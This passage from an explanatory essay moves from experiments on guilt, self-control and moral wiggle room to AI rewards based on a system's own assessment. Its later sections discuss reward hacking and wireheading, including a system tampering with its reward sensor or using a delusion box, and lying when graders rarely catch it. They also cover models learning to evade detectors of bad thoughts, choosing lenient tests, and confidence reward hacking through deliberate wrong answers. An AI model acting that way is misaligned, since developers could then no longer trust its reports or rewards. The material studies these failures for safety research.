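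### Experiments on guilt

Researchers have to measure second-order beliefs to test for guilt aversion. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) used a version of the trust game in which sharing gave B $10 and gave A a five-in-six chance of $12. If A received nothing, she could not tell whether B had kept the money or she had just been unlucky. After everyone had chosen, each A guessed what percentage of the Bs had shared, and each B guessed the average guess of the As who had trusted. A guess within five percentage points of the correct answer earned $5.

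In the treatment without messages, Bs who shared thought that As expected 54 percent of Bs to share, while Bs who kept the money thought As expected 40 percent to share. In other treatments, B could first send A a written message, and promises to share greatly increased cooperation. This fits guilt aversion, since a promise that A believes raises her expectations, which makes letting her down more unpleasant for B. Vanberg (2008) notes in *Why do people keep their promises* that second-order beliefs predicted sharing both with and without messages.

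But B's behaviour might explain his second-order belief, rather than the reverse. People tend to assume that others think and act as they do, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. A B who shares for any reason, such as generosity, may believe that most Bs share and that As therefore expect it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged this possibility.

*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) removed the effect by telling each B what his partner had guessed. The partners did not know anyone would pass on their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If guilt mattered, Bs whose partners expected more should have given more.

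| Experiment | Pairs in the analysis | Correlation between A's guess and B's generosity |
|---|---|---|
| B divides money that A has no control over | 84 | −0.08 |
| A can send money, which is multiplied by five, and B can return some | 88 | 0.09 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 44 | −0.07 |

None of these correlations differs significantly from zero. In the last experiment, the partners of Bs who shared expected slightly less sharing, on average, than the partners of Bs who kept the money.

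These results suggest that false consensus accounts for much of the earlier correlation, but they do not rule out guilt. With 88 pairs, the data are still consistent with a true correlation of almost 0.3. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also point out that Bs learned the experimenters had withheld something from their partners, and may have wondered what else the experimenters were hiding. Other motives could cancel out the effect of guilt in the average. Some people may enjoy giving more than their partner expects, or resent a partner who expects too much. People who repay kindness may also share less when A expected more, because trusting B was then less of a favour and more of a profitable choice.

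Promises raise a similar problem, since people may keep their word whatever anyone expects. Vanberg separated this motive from guilt aversion by sometimes replacing a promiser's partner with someone who had received a promise from another person. The promiser knew about the switch but the new partner did not, so the new partner still had high expectations even though the promiser had promised them nothing. The results favoured commitment to one's own word as the explanation. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied second-order beliefs experimentally and found evidence for guilt aversion. Cartwright (2019), in *A survey of belief-based guilt aversion in trust and dictator games*, concludes that the evidence is consistent with guilt aversion, but that guilt aversion is hard to distinguish from following an internalised norm.

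### Expectations of one's own behaviour

A single person can also play a psychological game with themselves, because what they expect to do may affect what they later want to do. The models of anticipatory utility described earlier add the pleasure of anticipation to the utility of the outcome. *Utility from anticipation and personal equilibrium* (Kőszegi, 2010) also lets expectations change how much a person values an outcome. In a personal equilibrium, the person makes the best choice in each period given their expectations, and those expectations correctly predict what they will do.

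The survey by Battigalli and Dufwenberg gives an example of disappointment. A woman can take a sure 0.7 or bet on a coin toss that pays 2 or nothing. If she receives less than she expected, she loses extra utility equal to the shortfall. If she plans to take the sure amount, it is worth 0.7 to her, while switching to the bet would be worth 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If she plans to bet, she expects 1, so the bet is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while switching to the sure amount would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Each plan is therefore a personal equilibrium, although the first is better for her. Kőszegi gives the similar case of a pessimist who becomes too lethargic to exercise or study and so fulfils her own low expectations.

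Disappointment can make people want all of the truth but not part of it. Kőszegi considers someone who dislikes a disappointment more than she likes an equivalent pleasant surprise, and is otherwise indifferent to living with uncertainty. For two outcomes i and j, let T be the utility she loses by getting the worse one when she expected the better, minus the utility she gains by getting the better one when she expected the worse. Learning the outcome in advance prevents both, and this is worth

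value of full information = Σ pᵢ pⱼ Tᵢⱼ

where the sum covers each pair of outcomes once.

Suppose a job seeker is equally likely to get a great job, a mediocre one or a poor one. T is 24 for great and poor, 2 for great and mediocre, and 1 for mediocre and poor. Without any information, her expected loss from disappointment is (24 + 2 + 1)/9 = 3, so full information, which removes that loss, is worth 3. Now suppose she can learn only whether she has the mediocre job. With probability two thirds she doesn't, which leaves her an even chance of the great job or the poor one and an expected loss of 24/4 = 6. Her average loss before she asks is therefore 4, which is more than if she learned nothing. She should refuse the partial news, since it would probably leave her exposed to the disappointment she minds most. The calculation leaves out any disappointment she would feel on hearing the news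 itself.

### Keeping a future self in line

People may also refuse information because they don't trust themselves to use it well. Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti showed in 2000 that this can be rational for someone with present bias, who gives extra weight to whatever happens now. This holds even if the person's preferences don't depend on beliefs.

For example, suppose a man will have the chance to smoke next month. Smoking would give him 1 unit of pleasure immediately, but might cause an illness much later that would lower his utility by 10 units. He counts anything in the future at half its value. Today, the pleasure and the illness are both in the future, so he wants to smoke only if the risk of illness is below 10 percent. Next month the pleasure will be immediate, so he will smoke if the risk is below 20 percent. He currently puts the risk at 25 percent, so without new information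 he won't smoke. A study that might lower his estimate to 15 percent could lead him to smoke when his present self thinks he shouldn't. He would welcome a study that might lower it to 5 percent, because his present and future selves would then agree on smoking.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole applied similar reasoning to self-confidence in 2002. A person with present bias tends to give up on hard tasks too easily, and confidence in their ability can offset this. Suppose a student can do some work next month that takes effort worth 1 to her and brings a later reward worth 4 if she succeeds. She counts the future at half its value. Today she wants to do the work if her chance of success is above 25 percent, but next month she will do it only if the chance is above 50 percent. If she believes her chance is 60 percent and an aptitude test might lower that estimate to 40 percent, she should refuse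 the test, because at 40 percent she would give up on work that is still worth attempting.

The table shows the expected value of each choice as judged today, leaving out the discount that applies equally to everything in the future. Each test has two equally likely results.

| Person and current belief | Possible beliefs after the test | Value without the test | Value with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
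| Smoker, 25% risk of illness | 15% or 35% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Smoker, 25% risk of illness | 5% or 45% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Student, 60% chance of success | 40% or 80% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Student, 60% chance of success | 20% or 100% | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Whether people want the information also depends on their confidence. A student who puts her chance of success at 40 percent will not work anyway, so she has nothing to lose from a test that might raise her estimate to 60 percent. Refusing evidence is rational only for someone who is confident enough to act now but might not be after seeing it.

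In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can also protect their confidence by forgetting bad news. But they know their memory is selective, so having no bad memories does not fully reassure them. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who took care to record facts that went against his theories because he knew he was likely to forget them.

### Moral wiggle room

Ignorance can also protect a person's view of their own character. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment in which one participant, the dictator, chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous recipient. In the baseline version, option A gave the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B gave each of them $5. Seventy-four percent of the dictators chose B, giving up $1 to be fair.

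In another version, the dictators still received $6 from A and $5 from B, but did not know what the recipient would receive. The recipient's payments were equally likely to be the same as in the baseline or reversed, which made A better for both people. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent did not. When the payments were the same as in the baseline, only 38 percent of dictators chose the fair option.

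Concern for the recipient's earnings cannot explain this. Suppose a dictator values each dollar for the recipient at w. In the baseline, the fair option is worth 5 + 5w and the selfish one 6 + w, so the dictator is fair if w is above 0.25. In the other version, choosing A without looking is worth 6 + 3w on average. Looking first and then choosing fairly is worth 5 + 5w in half of the cases and 6 + 5w in the other half. The average is 5.5 + 5w, which is again better if w is above 0.25. So exactly the people who are fair in the baseline should click, and both versions should produce the same share of fair choices when the payments are the same. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair to themselves or to others.

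In 2017, Zachary Grossman and Joël van der Weele published a model of the self-image explanation. In it, people are unsure how much they care about others and treat their own behaviour as evidence. Someone who takes the $6 knowing that it leaves the recipient with $1 learns that they are selfish. Someone who takes it without looking learns less, even though they know they chose not to look, because other people who don't look might have been fair if they had known.

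Consider a dictator with a w of only 0.1. In the baseline, the selfish option is worth 6.1 and the fair one 5.5, so the dictator chooses fairly only if knowingly choosing the selfish option would damage their self-image by more than 0.6. Suppose it would. In the other version, looking and then choosing fairly is worth 6.0 on average, while not looking is worth 6.3, so the dictator should refuse the information if ignorance damages their self-image by less than 0.3. People who care a lot about the recipient will look, and so may people who care about neither the recipient nor their self-image, since they lose nothing by looking.

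Grossman and van der Weele's experiments support this account. Many participants who did not look at the information before deciding were curious enough to click on it afterwards, when it could no longer put pressure on them to be fair. Some participants paid to remain ignorant.

Other researchers have found the basic pattern many times, beginning with Larson and Capra's 2009 replication. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues combined more than 33,000 decisions by about 6,500 people in experiments of this kind. On average, 40 percent of participants avoided the information, and having that option reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points compared with giving everyone the information. That is less than half the drop in the original experiment, which had only 19 dictators in its baseline version.

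Some people stay ignorant without looking for an excuse. In a 2014 study by Grossman, 45 percent of dictators remained ignorant when they had to click to see the information. The share fell to 25 percent when they had to click either way, and to 3 percent when they had to click to avoid the information. Much of the apparent avoidance may therefore be inertia, although people might also find ignorance a weaker excuse when they have to ask for it. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested the role of image concerns directly with more than 4,000 participants. They found that these concerns lead people to avoid information, but considerably less than researchers had assumed, and that inattention and confusion also contribute.

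Vu and colleagues' data suggest that excuses still play some part in why people stay ignorant. People who chose to look were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose the altruistic option than people who received the information automatically. The two groups should have been about equally generous if inattention were the only reason for ignorance, so the gap suggests that less generous people were less likely to look.

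Ignorance also works as an excuse with other people, at least partly. In a 2014 experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, observers punished dictators less for causing an unfair outcome without looking at the consequences first than for causing the same outcome knowingly. The excuse may be weaker when someone has already done the decision-maker a favour. Van der Weele and colleagues reported in the same year that giving second movers in a trust game an excuse for selfishness did not significantly reduce how much they returned.

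## What it means to reward an AI system for its own assessment

People care about beliefs because of hope, guilt or self-image. An AI system's reward can depend on its beliefs simply because its developers compute the reward from them. A self-assessment signal is a training reward that comes from the system's own grade, confidence or estimate of success. If confident outputs earn more reward, training makes them more common, whether or not the system enjoys being confident.

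Developers have little use for such a signal when they can check the outcome cheaply, as they can by running a program. It is more attractive for open-ended work, such as a long biography in which someone would have to look up every claim. Developers can also combine the two:

reward = (1 − w) × outcome + w × self-assessment

Here w is the weight on the system's own assessment. If w is zero, the reward depends only on what happens, like u(a, s) in the standard theory. If w is above zero, the reward also depends on the system's assessment, like u(a, s, p).

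### Forms of self-assessment

The most direct way to reward an AI system for its own assessment is to use a grade it writes for its work, which researchers have tried in experiments. For example, the system finishes a program and writes that it deserves nine out of ten, and the training procedure uses 0.9 as the reward.

Developers can also reward a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the reward can be the probability of the answer it chose. A related method rewards agreement among the model's answers to the same question. If the model answers a question ten times and says "12" in seven of them, those seven answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, even if the right answer is 15.

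During a long task, the training procedure can also score each step by how much it raises a value estimate, before any reward arrives. A step that raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 then becomes more likely. In *Reward Function Design*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) notes that systems with a learned value estimate also tend to judge new plans by that estimate. The real reward corrects the estimate only after the system has carried out a plan, which may be too late if the plan was to change the reward itself.

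Finally, developers can read the reward from the model's internal states. They do this with a probe, a small program that learns to detect a concept, such as doubt about a claim, from the numbers inside a neural network. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the interpretability company Goodfire that used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to correct its own false claims. A stronger model first labelled claims as true or false and corrections as good or bad, and the probes learned to predict these labels from Gemma's internal states. When a probe flagged a claim during training, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections.

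When it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, the finished system was 58 percent less likely than the original model to make false claims. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place, while 35 came from inserting corrections as it wrote, which improved the rest of the text, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Scoring a correction with probes was about 90 times cheaper than having the stronger model score it.

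The reward in this system comes from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so it is not quite a self-assessment. The probes read the frozen copy's internal states as it processed text from the model in training. That model could raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own internal states. The frozen copy also graded each correction for clarity and relevance, and the training procedure multiplied these grades by the probe's score.

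Value estimates are standard in reinforcement learning, but rewards based on internal states are unusual. Byrnes (2025) observes in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that almost every reward function in published work on reinforcement learning and language models depends only on visible behaviour or the state of the world. A written self-grade counts as visible behaviour because the reward depends on the text, not on what the model computed before writing it.

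### Rewards from an outside grader's belief

Many AI systems learn from a person or another model that judges their work. A rater approves an answer if she believes it is correct, so the reward depends on her belief as well as on the answer. Payoffs in psychological games depend on beliefs in the same way. The system can get more reward by doing better work or by raising the rater's opinion of the work.

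Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. Suppose an unnoticed lie scores 1 point more than the truth, and a lie that the grader catches scores 4 points less than the truth. If the grader catches one lie in ten, lying scores 0.5 points more on average, so training makes it more common. Training would discourage lying only if the grader caught more than one lie in five. Byrnes argues that even planting fake opportunities to misbehave would mainly teach a capable system to recognise them, much as punishing a prisoner for failed escapes doesn't stop him wanting to leave.

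A perfectly rational grader who knew how the system chose what to show would have some protection against being misled, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example. Human raters often don't know how the system chooses. Many developers also replace raters with a reward model, a network that predicts the raters' judgments and may not change while the system learns to exploit it. Average approval can then rise without the work improving.

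Self-assessment may not solve this problem, even though the system may have information about mistakes that no outsider would notice. Training changes the same network that evaluates the work, so it may make the evaluation more favourable instead of making the work better.

| Signal | Source of the reward | How it could rise without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Written grade | Text the system writes about its work | The system writes higher grades |
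| Confidence | Probability the model gives to its answer | The model becomes surer of the same answer |
| Agreement | Match between several answers | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Value estimate | Learned forecast of later reward | The system reaches situations that the forecast overrates |
| Internal state | Probe that reads the network | The network changes what the probe sees |
| Outside grader's belief | Person or another model | The system hides its mistakes |

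### Beliefs and reports of beliefs

A system that reports being "almost certain" may not act as if it were. If developers reward a model for stating high confidence, it might learn to write "almost certain" after every answer while still behaving cautiously when it has reason to doubt. Training might instead raise its internal confidence, so that it also stops looking for mistakes. The model would then resemble the agents in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory of optimal expectations, who act on their pleasant beliefs. The model might also learn to give answers that deserve more confidence, which is what the developers wanted.

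This distinction makes sense only if a model has something like confidence apart from what it writes. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They first measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its chosen answer and by asking it to rate its certainty in a separate step. They asked the same questions again but let the models decline to answer.

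All four models in the main analysis, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, tended to decline questions on which their confidence had been low, roughly as if they were applying a threshold. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as other factors, such as the topic of the question or how easily a search could find relevant facts. When Kumaran and colleagues told the models which threshold to use, the models adjusted how often they abstained accordingly.

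To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered the internal states of Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and calculated the average difference between its internal states in the two groups. Adding this difference while Gemma processed new questions made it decline to answer less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. Because all 50 answers were correct, the difference did not simply reflect whether Gemma knew the answer.

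Kumaran and colleagues sorted the 50 questions by how much more probability Gemma gave to its best answer than to declining. That weakens this part of the evidence, since the change may have acted partly on Gemma's inclination to decline and not only on its confidence. The earlier correlations don't have this weakness, because the researchers measured confidence before the models had the option to decline.

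The experiment also showed that a model's reports can differ from its confidence. The models' stated certainty was worse than their answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet it helped to predict when they would decline to answer, even after accounting for those probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues decoded the models' internal states just before the answer and found more information about confidence than either measure captured. A reward based on stated certainty or answer probability therefore depends on only part of what guides the model's decisions, and could change that part without changing the rest.

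### Being shaped by a reward and wanting it

Training a system with a reward does not necessarily make it want the reward. A model that received more reward for tested programs might come to pursue working programs, passing tests or reward itself, and all three aims could produce the same behaviour in training. Or it might learn only a habit of running tests.

Byrnes gives the example that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would strongly activate the brain's reward system. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change the reward to suit what they already want. In Byrnes's view, a reward function is just whatever occupies a particular place in the training algorithm. If training could continue forever in a limited environment that the system had explored completely, most algorithms would produce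 a system that maximises reward. Under realistic conditions, a trained system might not know or care about the reward.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have reason to interfere with its reward. Their agent starts out uncertain about its goal and learns about it from observation. Suppose its designers send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent may infer that its goal is to satisfy them, or that its goal is to make the reward arrive. Both explanations predict every reward it has received equally well, so Bayes's rule leaves their relative probability unchanged. If the agent initially assigned a probability of 0.1 to the explanation that only the reward matters, a million more rewards would not change it.

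The agent can act on both possibilities. If it can take control of the reward without much disruption to its other work, doing so raises its expected success under the second explanation and hardly lowers it under the first. Researchers call this wireheading, which means raising the measured reward by acting on the measurement instead of the task. The name comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains.

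Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that forms hypotheses about its goal and uses them to plan, while Byrnes describes systems whose training may have given them other goals or none. Byrnes also expects this difference to shrink, because continued training tends to fit a system's motivations more closely to the reward, including the errors in it. Stopping training early might prevent this but could leave the system with motivations that generalise badly.

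A system rewarded for its own assessment will behave differently in new situations depending on whether it has only learned habits or pursues a high assessment. With only habits, it might skip a check because doing so was rewarded in training. If it pursues a high assessment, it might also protect that assessment in ways it never tried in training, such as altering the code that records it.

### The delusion box

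The formal study of such agents began before large language models. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined an agent with a "delusion box" that can replace anything it observes of the world with whatever the agent chooses. The agent is an idealised planner that considers every program that could describe its surroundings, so no real computer could run it. Ring and Orseau asked which goals would lead it to use the box.

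An agent that maximises reward can set its observed reward to the highest possible value, 1, forever. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it can expect by working honestly. Then

using the box ≥ P × 1

not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1

The second line generously assumes that honest work earns full reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.7, that threshold is about 0.77, and a curious agent can usually learn enough to pass it.

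Three other agents have no separate reward signal. One has a goal that it recognises from its observations, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps without the box, but the box can fake the right observation in one, the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds 1/512. Another agent gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The last agent gets utility from knowledge, which it gains through observations that rule out possible worlds. It does not keep using the box, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from observations it wrote itself.

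| Agent's aim | Uses the delusion box? | Still observes the world while using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Yes |
| A goal recognised from observations | Yes | No |
| Correct predictions | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | Not consistently | Does not apply |

The last column matters for information avoidance. All three kinds of agent deceive themselves, but the reward-seeking agent only has to falsify the number that represents its reward and can keep observing everything else. The agents that seek a goal or correct predictions have to replace their observations, so they lose information about the world.

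Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that could alter the agent's code. Under simple conditions, they argue, a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves like an agent that aims only to survive, since only damage to its code can reduce its reward. It therefore has a reason to keep learning about threats, and must choose between the box's false observations and the information it needs to stay safe. Ring and Orseau call their results statements with supporting arguments rather than theorems. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent also assumes that the agent already knows how its environment works.

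### Utility from a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replied that an agent should value the state of the world and not what it observes. In his design, the agent first infers the most probable model of its environment from its past actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the model:

utility = Σ P(state | history, model) × u(state)

Suppose a robot has to keep a lamp lit and puts the chance that the lamp is on at 0.7. If it taped a picture of a lit lamp over its camera, that probability and its utility would both stay at 0.7, because the robot's model includes the tape. Walking over to the lamp and making sure it is on would raise both to 1.

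The robot's utility is still a kind of self-assessment, its own estimate of how well things are going. Because this utility is proportional to the robot's belief, it gives the robot no reason to avoid evidence. This depends on the robot updating its beliefs according to the evidence. If training instead adjusted the beliefs to raise the estimate, the robot could come to believe that the lamp was on without checking.

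The design also requires the designer to describe what the agent should value before the agent has learned its model, for example by supplying pictures of a lamp, and the description then has to match something in the model. Hibbard accepts that this will not work in every possible environment but expects it to work for machines that people build to act in the physical world. He shows with two examples that such agents avoid self-delusion but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. In a short reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) adds that the agent needs an accurate model. He argues that without one, it would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

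### Learning what to value from reward

Specifying utility in advance is hard when the aim is vague, such as making people happy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an agent that instead treats reward as evidence about what its designer values. This is not enough by itself, because the agent may tamper with the evidence.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent playing chess thinks there is a two-thirds chance that its designer values a loss at −1 and a one-third chance that the designer values it at 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to read 1. A genuine reading of 1 after a loss would prove that the designer likes losses, so the agent becomes certain of this and values the loss at 1. It has made up evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and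 Hutter prove that without further restrictions, such an agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent does.

Their solution uses two predictions. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the sensor will show reward r in state s, and let C(r | s) be the probability that the designer's true values would produce that reward. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state the action might lead to. After a loss, the designer's values would produce a reward of 1 with probability one third, while the rigged sensor would show it for certain. The action therefore fails the test.

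Everitt and Hutter prove that any permitted action leaves the agent's beliefs about the designer's values unchanged on average, as honest evidence does under Bayes's rule. The agent can still learn from each reward, but it can't choose an action in the expectation that the evidence will favour an easier goal. In the chess example, it values a loss at ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it prefers the neutral position.

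The proof needs several assumptions:

1. The two predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered with the sensor.
2. At least one permitted action is always available.
3. The sensor works unless the agent deliberately interferes with it.

The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem. The designer also needs a suitable set of possible values and initial probabilities for them. The test only removes the agent's motive to tamper and doesn't rule out all tampering, since a sensor stuck at 0 would pass in the neutral position. In a simulation with 20 states, the ordinary agent always chose a state with a falsely high reward, while the new agent chose only permitted actions.

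Both designs assume an agent that plans with explicit probabilities about the world. A language model has no separate utility function that a designer could connect to its model of the world, so developers can't easily apply either design to the systems they now train with self-assessment signals.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Hibbard wanted rewards to depend on the agent's beliefs so that it would not deceive itself. Byrnes studies belief-dependent rewards for a different reason. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, and argues that a powerful agent with such a reward would learn to misbehave whenever nobody could notice. He thinks people often behave well in private because their brains can generate reward from thoughts. For example, he would refuse to let a planet of distant aliens die for a small treat, even if nobody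 would ever know, because thinking about their suffering would distress him.

Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how this could work. Evolution could build a brain that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider hidden nearby. If only the sight caused distress, people could feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that part of the brain learns to predict the reaction from situations in which the spider is visible, and then responds to similar thoughts when the spider is out of sight. This part has to stop updating when no spider is in view, or it would learn that hidden spiders are harmless.

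With such a reward, an AI system gains nothing by looking away from something it already believes is there. But the reward may give it a reason not to find out, as when a patient avoids a medical test. Rewards that depend on thoughts can also be easy to earn. Byrnes argues that people feel pride by imagining how friends would see them, and guesses that a typical person might do this 10,000 times a day. This gives them a small reward without anyone's approval.

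For AI systems, the main objection is that training a network against a detector of bad thoughts also trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, cites this argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz and agrees that it applies to straightforward training of language models. Developers would then lose their best means of noticing the problem.

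He thinks a system more like the brain could avoid the most direct version of this failure. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and beliefs change to improve predictions while reward changes only desires. A detector could then read beliefs and affect reward without directly training the beliefs to evade it. A language model has no such division, and a reward can change any part of the network.

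The separation gives only partial protection. In a later correction, Byrnes describes a system that already has two ways to deceive, only one of which sets off the detector. If it happens to use the undetected one and earns more reward, it will use that one more often. He also says that people find ways around their own compassion. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and he says in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that it needs much more experimental data.

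Goodfire's frozen copy separates the grader from the model in training in a different way, because training can't alter the internal states that the probes read. The model can still learn to write text that the copy scores too highly, as it could with any other fixed grader.

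## When a reward for self-assessment discourages checking

Some self-assessment signals discourage an AI system from checking its work and others encourage it, depending on how the reward varies with the system's confidence. Suppose an AI system wrote the earlier program, which is correct with probability 0.7, and knows this probability. Before it receives its reward, the system can run a test that uses no resources and always reveals whether the program is correct. For now, suppose it can't repair a faulty program, so the test changes only what the system believes.

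The calculation follows from the earlier results about anticipatory utility, with reward in place of pleasure. The test leaves the system certain of success in 70 percent of cases and certain of failure in the other 30 percent. If R(p) is the expected reward for ending with a confidence of p, then

without the test = R(0.7)

with the test = 0.7 × R(1) + 0.3 × R(0)

### Five rewards for the same program

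| Reward | Without the test | With the test | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the program is correct | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |
| 1 if that confidence is at least 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | Discourages |
| 1 if that confidence is at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | Encourages |
| Confidence in the likelier verdict, "correct" or "faulty" | 0.7 | 1 | Encourages |
| Quadratic proper score | 0.79 | 1 | Encourages |

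A reward equal to the system's confidence doesn't affect its incentive to run a test, because its confidence after the test will, on average, equal its confidence before. If the reward is paid only when confidence is above a threshold, the effect depends on where the system starts. Testing can't increase the reward of a system already above the threshold, but a bad result can eliminate it. A system below the threshold has no reward to lose by testing.

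A system below the bar would do even better with a lenient test. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is in the same position, where the bar is the judge's threshold for conviction. With the bar at 0.9, the test with the highest expected reward passes every correct program and about 26 percent of the faulty ones. A pass raises the system's confidence to exactly 0.9, and 78 percent of programs pass, so the expected reward is 0.78 instead of 0.7. A system that could choose its own tests might therefore learn to pick one just strict enough for a pass to raise its confidence to the bar.

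A system rewarded for its confidence in whichever verdict is more likely has a reason to run the test, because finding a fault also makes it certain. This applies only if the system can change its answer. A model answering a question can switch to a better answer after checking, but if it must deliver a particular program, a bad result only lowers its confidence in that program.

The ability to repair faults can make checking more attractive. Suppose the system can repair half of the faulty programs it finds, but can't tell whether a repair has worked. If the reward equals confidence, testing earns an average of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. With the bar at 0.6, testing still earns only 0.7, because the system's confidence after a repair is 0.5. If 80 percent of repairs worked, its confidence after a repair would clear the bar, and testing would not reduce its reward.

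Developers can also offset the effect of the bar by rewarding the outcome. The perfect test adds 0.6 to the developer's payoff and costs the system 0.3 of its reward for clearing the bar at 0.6. If w is the weight on self-assessment, testing increases the combined reward when

(1 − w) × 0.6 > w × 0.3

This holds for any w below two thirds, so a small self-assessment signal wouldn't discourage this test. It could still discourage a test that improved decisions less.

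### Why proper scoring rules favour checking

A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. It compares the forecast with what happened, while the other rewards in the table depend only on the system's confidence. Under the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score, a system that reports a probability r that the program is correct earns

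1 − (1 − r)² if the program is correct

1 − r² if it is faulty

An honest report of 0.7 therefore earns 0.91 or 0.51, with an expected value of 0.79. After the perfect test, the system can report 1 or 0 and earn 1 either way.

Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, gives the example of paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. Under this rule, a system that is 70% confident that the program is correct would have an expected reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if it honestly reported 0.7, and 0.7 if it claimed to be certain. The rule therefore encourages the system to exaggerate. It also encourages the system to run the test, because knowing whether the program is correct would raise its reward to 1.

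Every proper scoring rule makes free evidence welcome, or at least harmless. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's belief p:

p × (score if correct) + (1 − p) × (score if faulty)

Each possible report has its own line. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster is always on the highest line for their belief, so the graph of their expected score follows the upper edge of all the lines. That edge can only bend upwards, which makes it convex. By Jensen's inequality, evidence therefore can't lower the honest forecaster's expected score on average. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also prove the converse, that any suitable convex function generates a proper scoring rule.

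The theorem about free information has the same structure. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) shows that every decision problem is equivalent to a scoring rule that is proper in a loose sense, which allows ties between reports. For the developer's decision, if the reported probability that the program is correct is above two thirds, the rule gives 1 for a correct program and −2 for a faulty one. Otherwise it gives 0. The system reports its belief and is scored as if it had made the best decision given that belief. A system with a proper score therefore benefits from information as an ordinary decision-maker does.

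Proper rules differ in how much they reward evidence. The quadratic score rewards a test by the average squared change in belief, which for the perfect test at a confidence of 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Suppose a developer scales it to give the test the same reward at that confidence. At a confidence of 0.97, the test is then worth 0.029 under the quadratic score and 0.046 under the logarithmic one. If running the test reduces the reward by 0.04, only the logarithmic score makes it worthwhile to look for the last few faults.

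Rewarding accurate confidence doesn't necessarily reward good work. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, point out that a model can earn a perfect quadratic score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting no confidence in its answer. They call this confidence reward hacking, and they observed it in training. The remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) is to add 1 for a correct answer. Leaving out the constant in the quadratic score, the reward becomes

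1 − (1 − r)² for a correct answer

−r² for a wrong answer

An honest model with a chance p of being right then has an expected reward of p², which is never worse than the zero it would get for a deliberate mistake. When p is 0.7, the test still raises the expected reward by 0.21, from 0.49 to 0.7.

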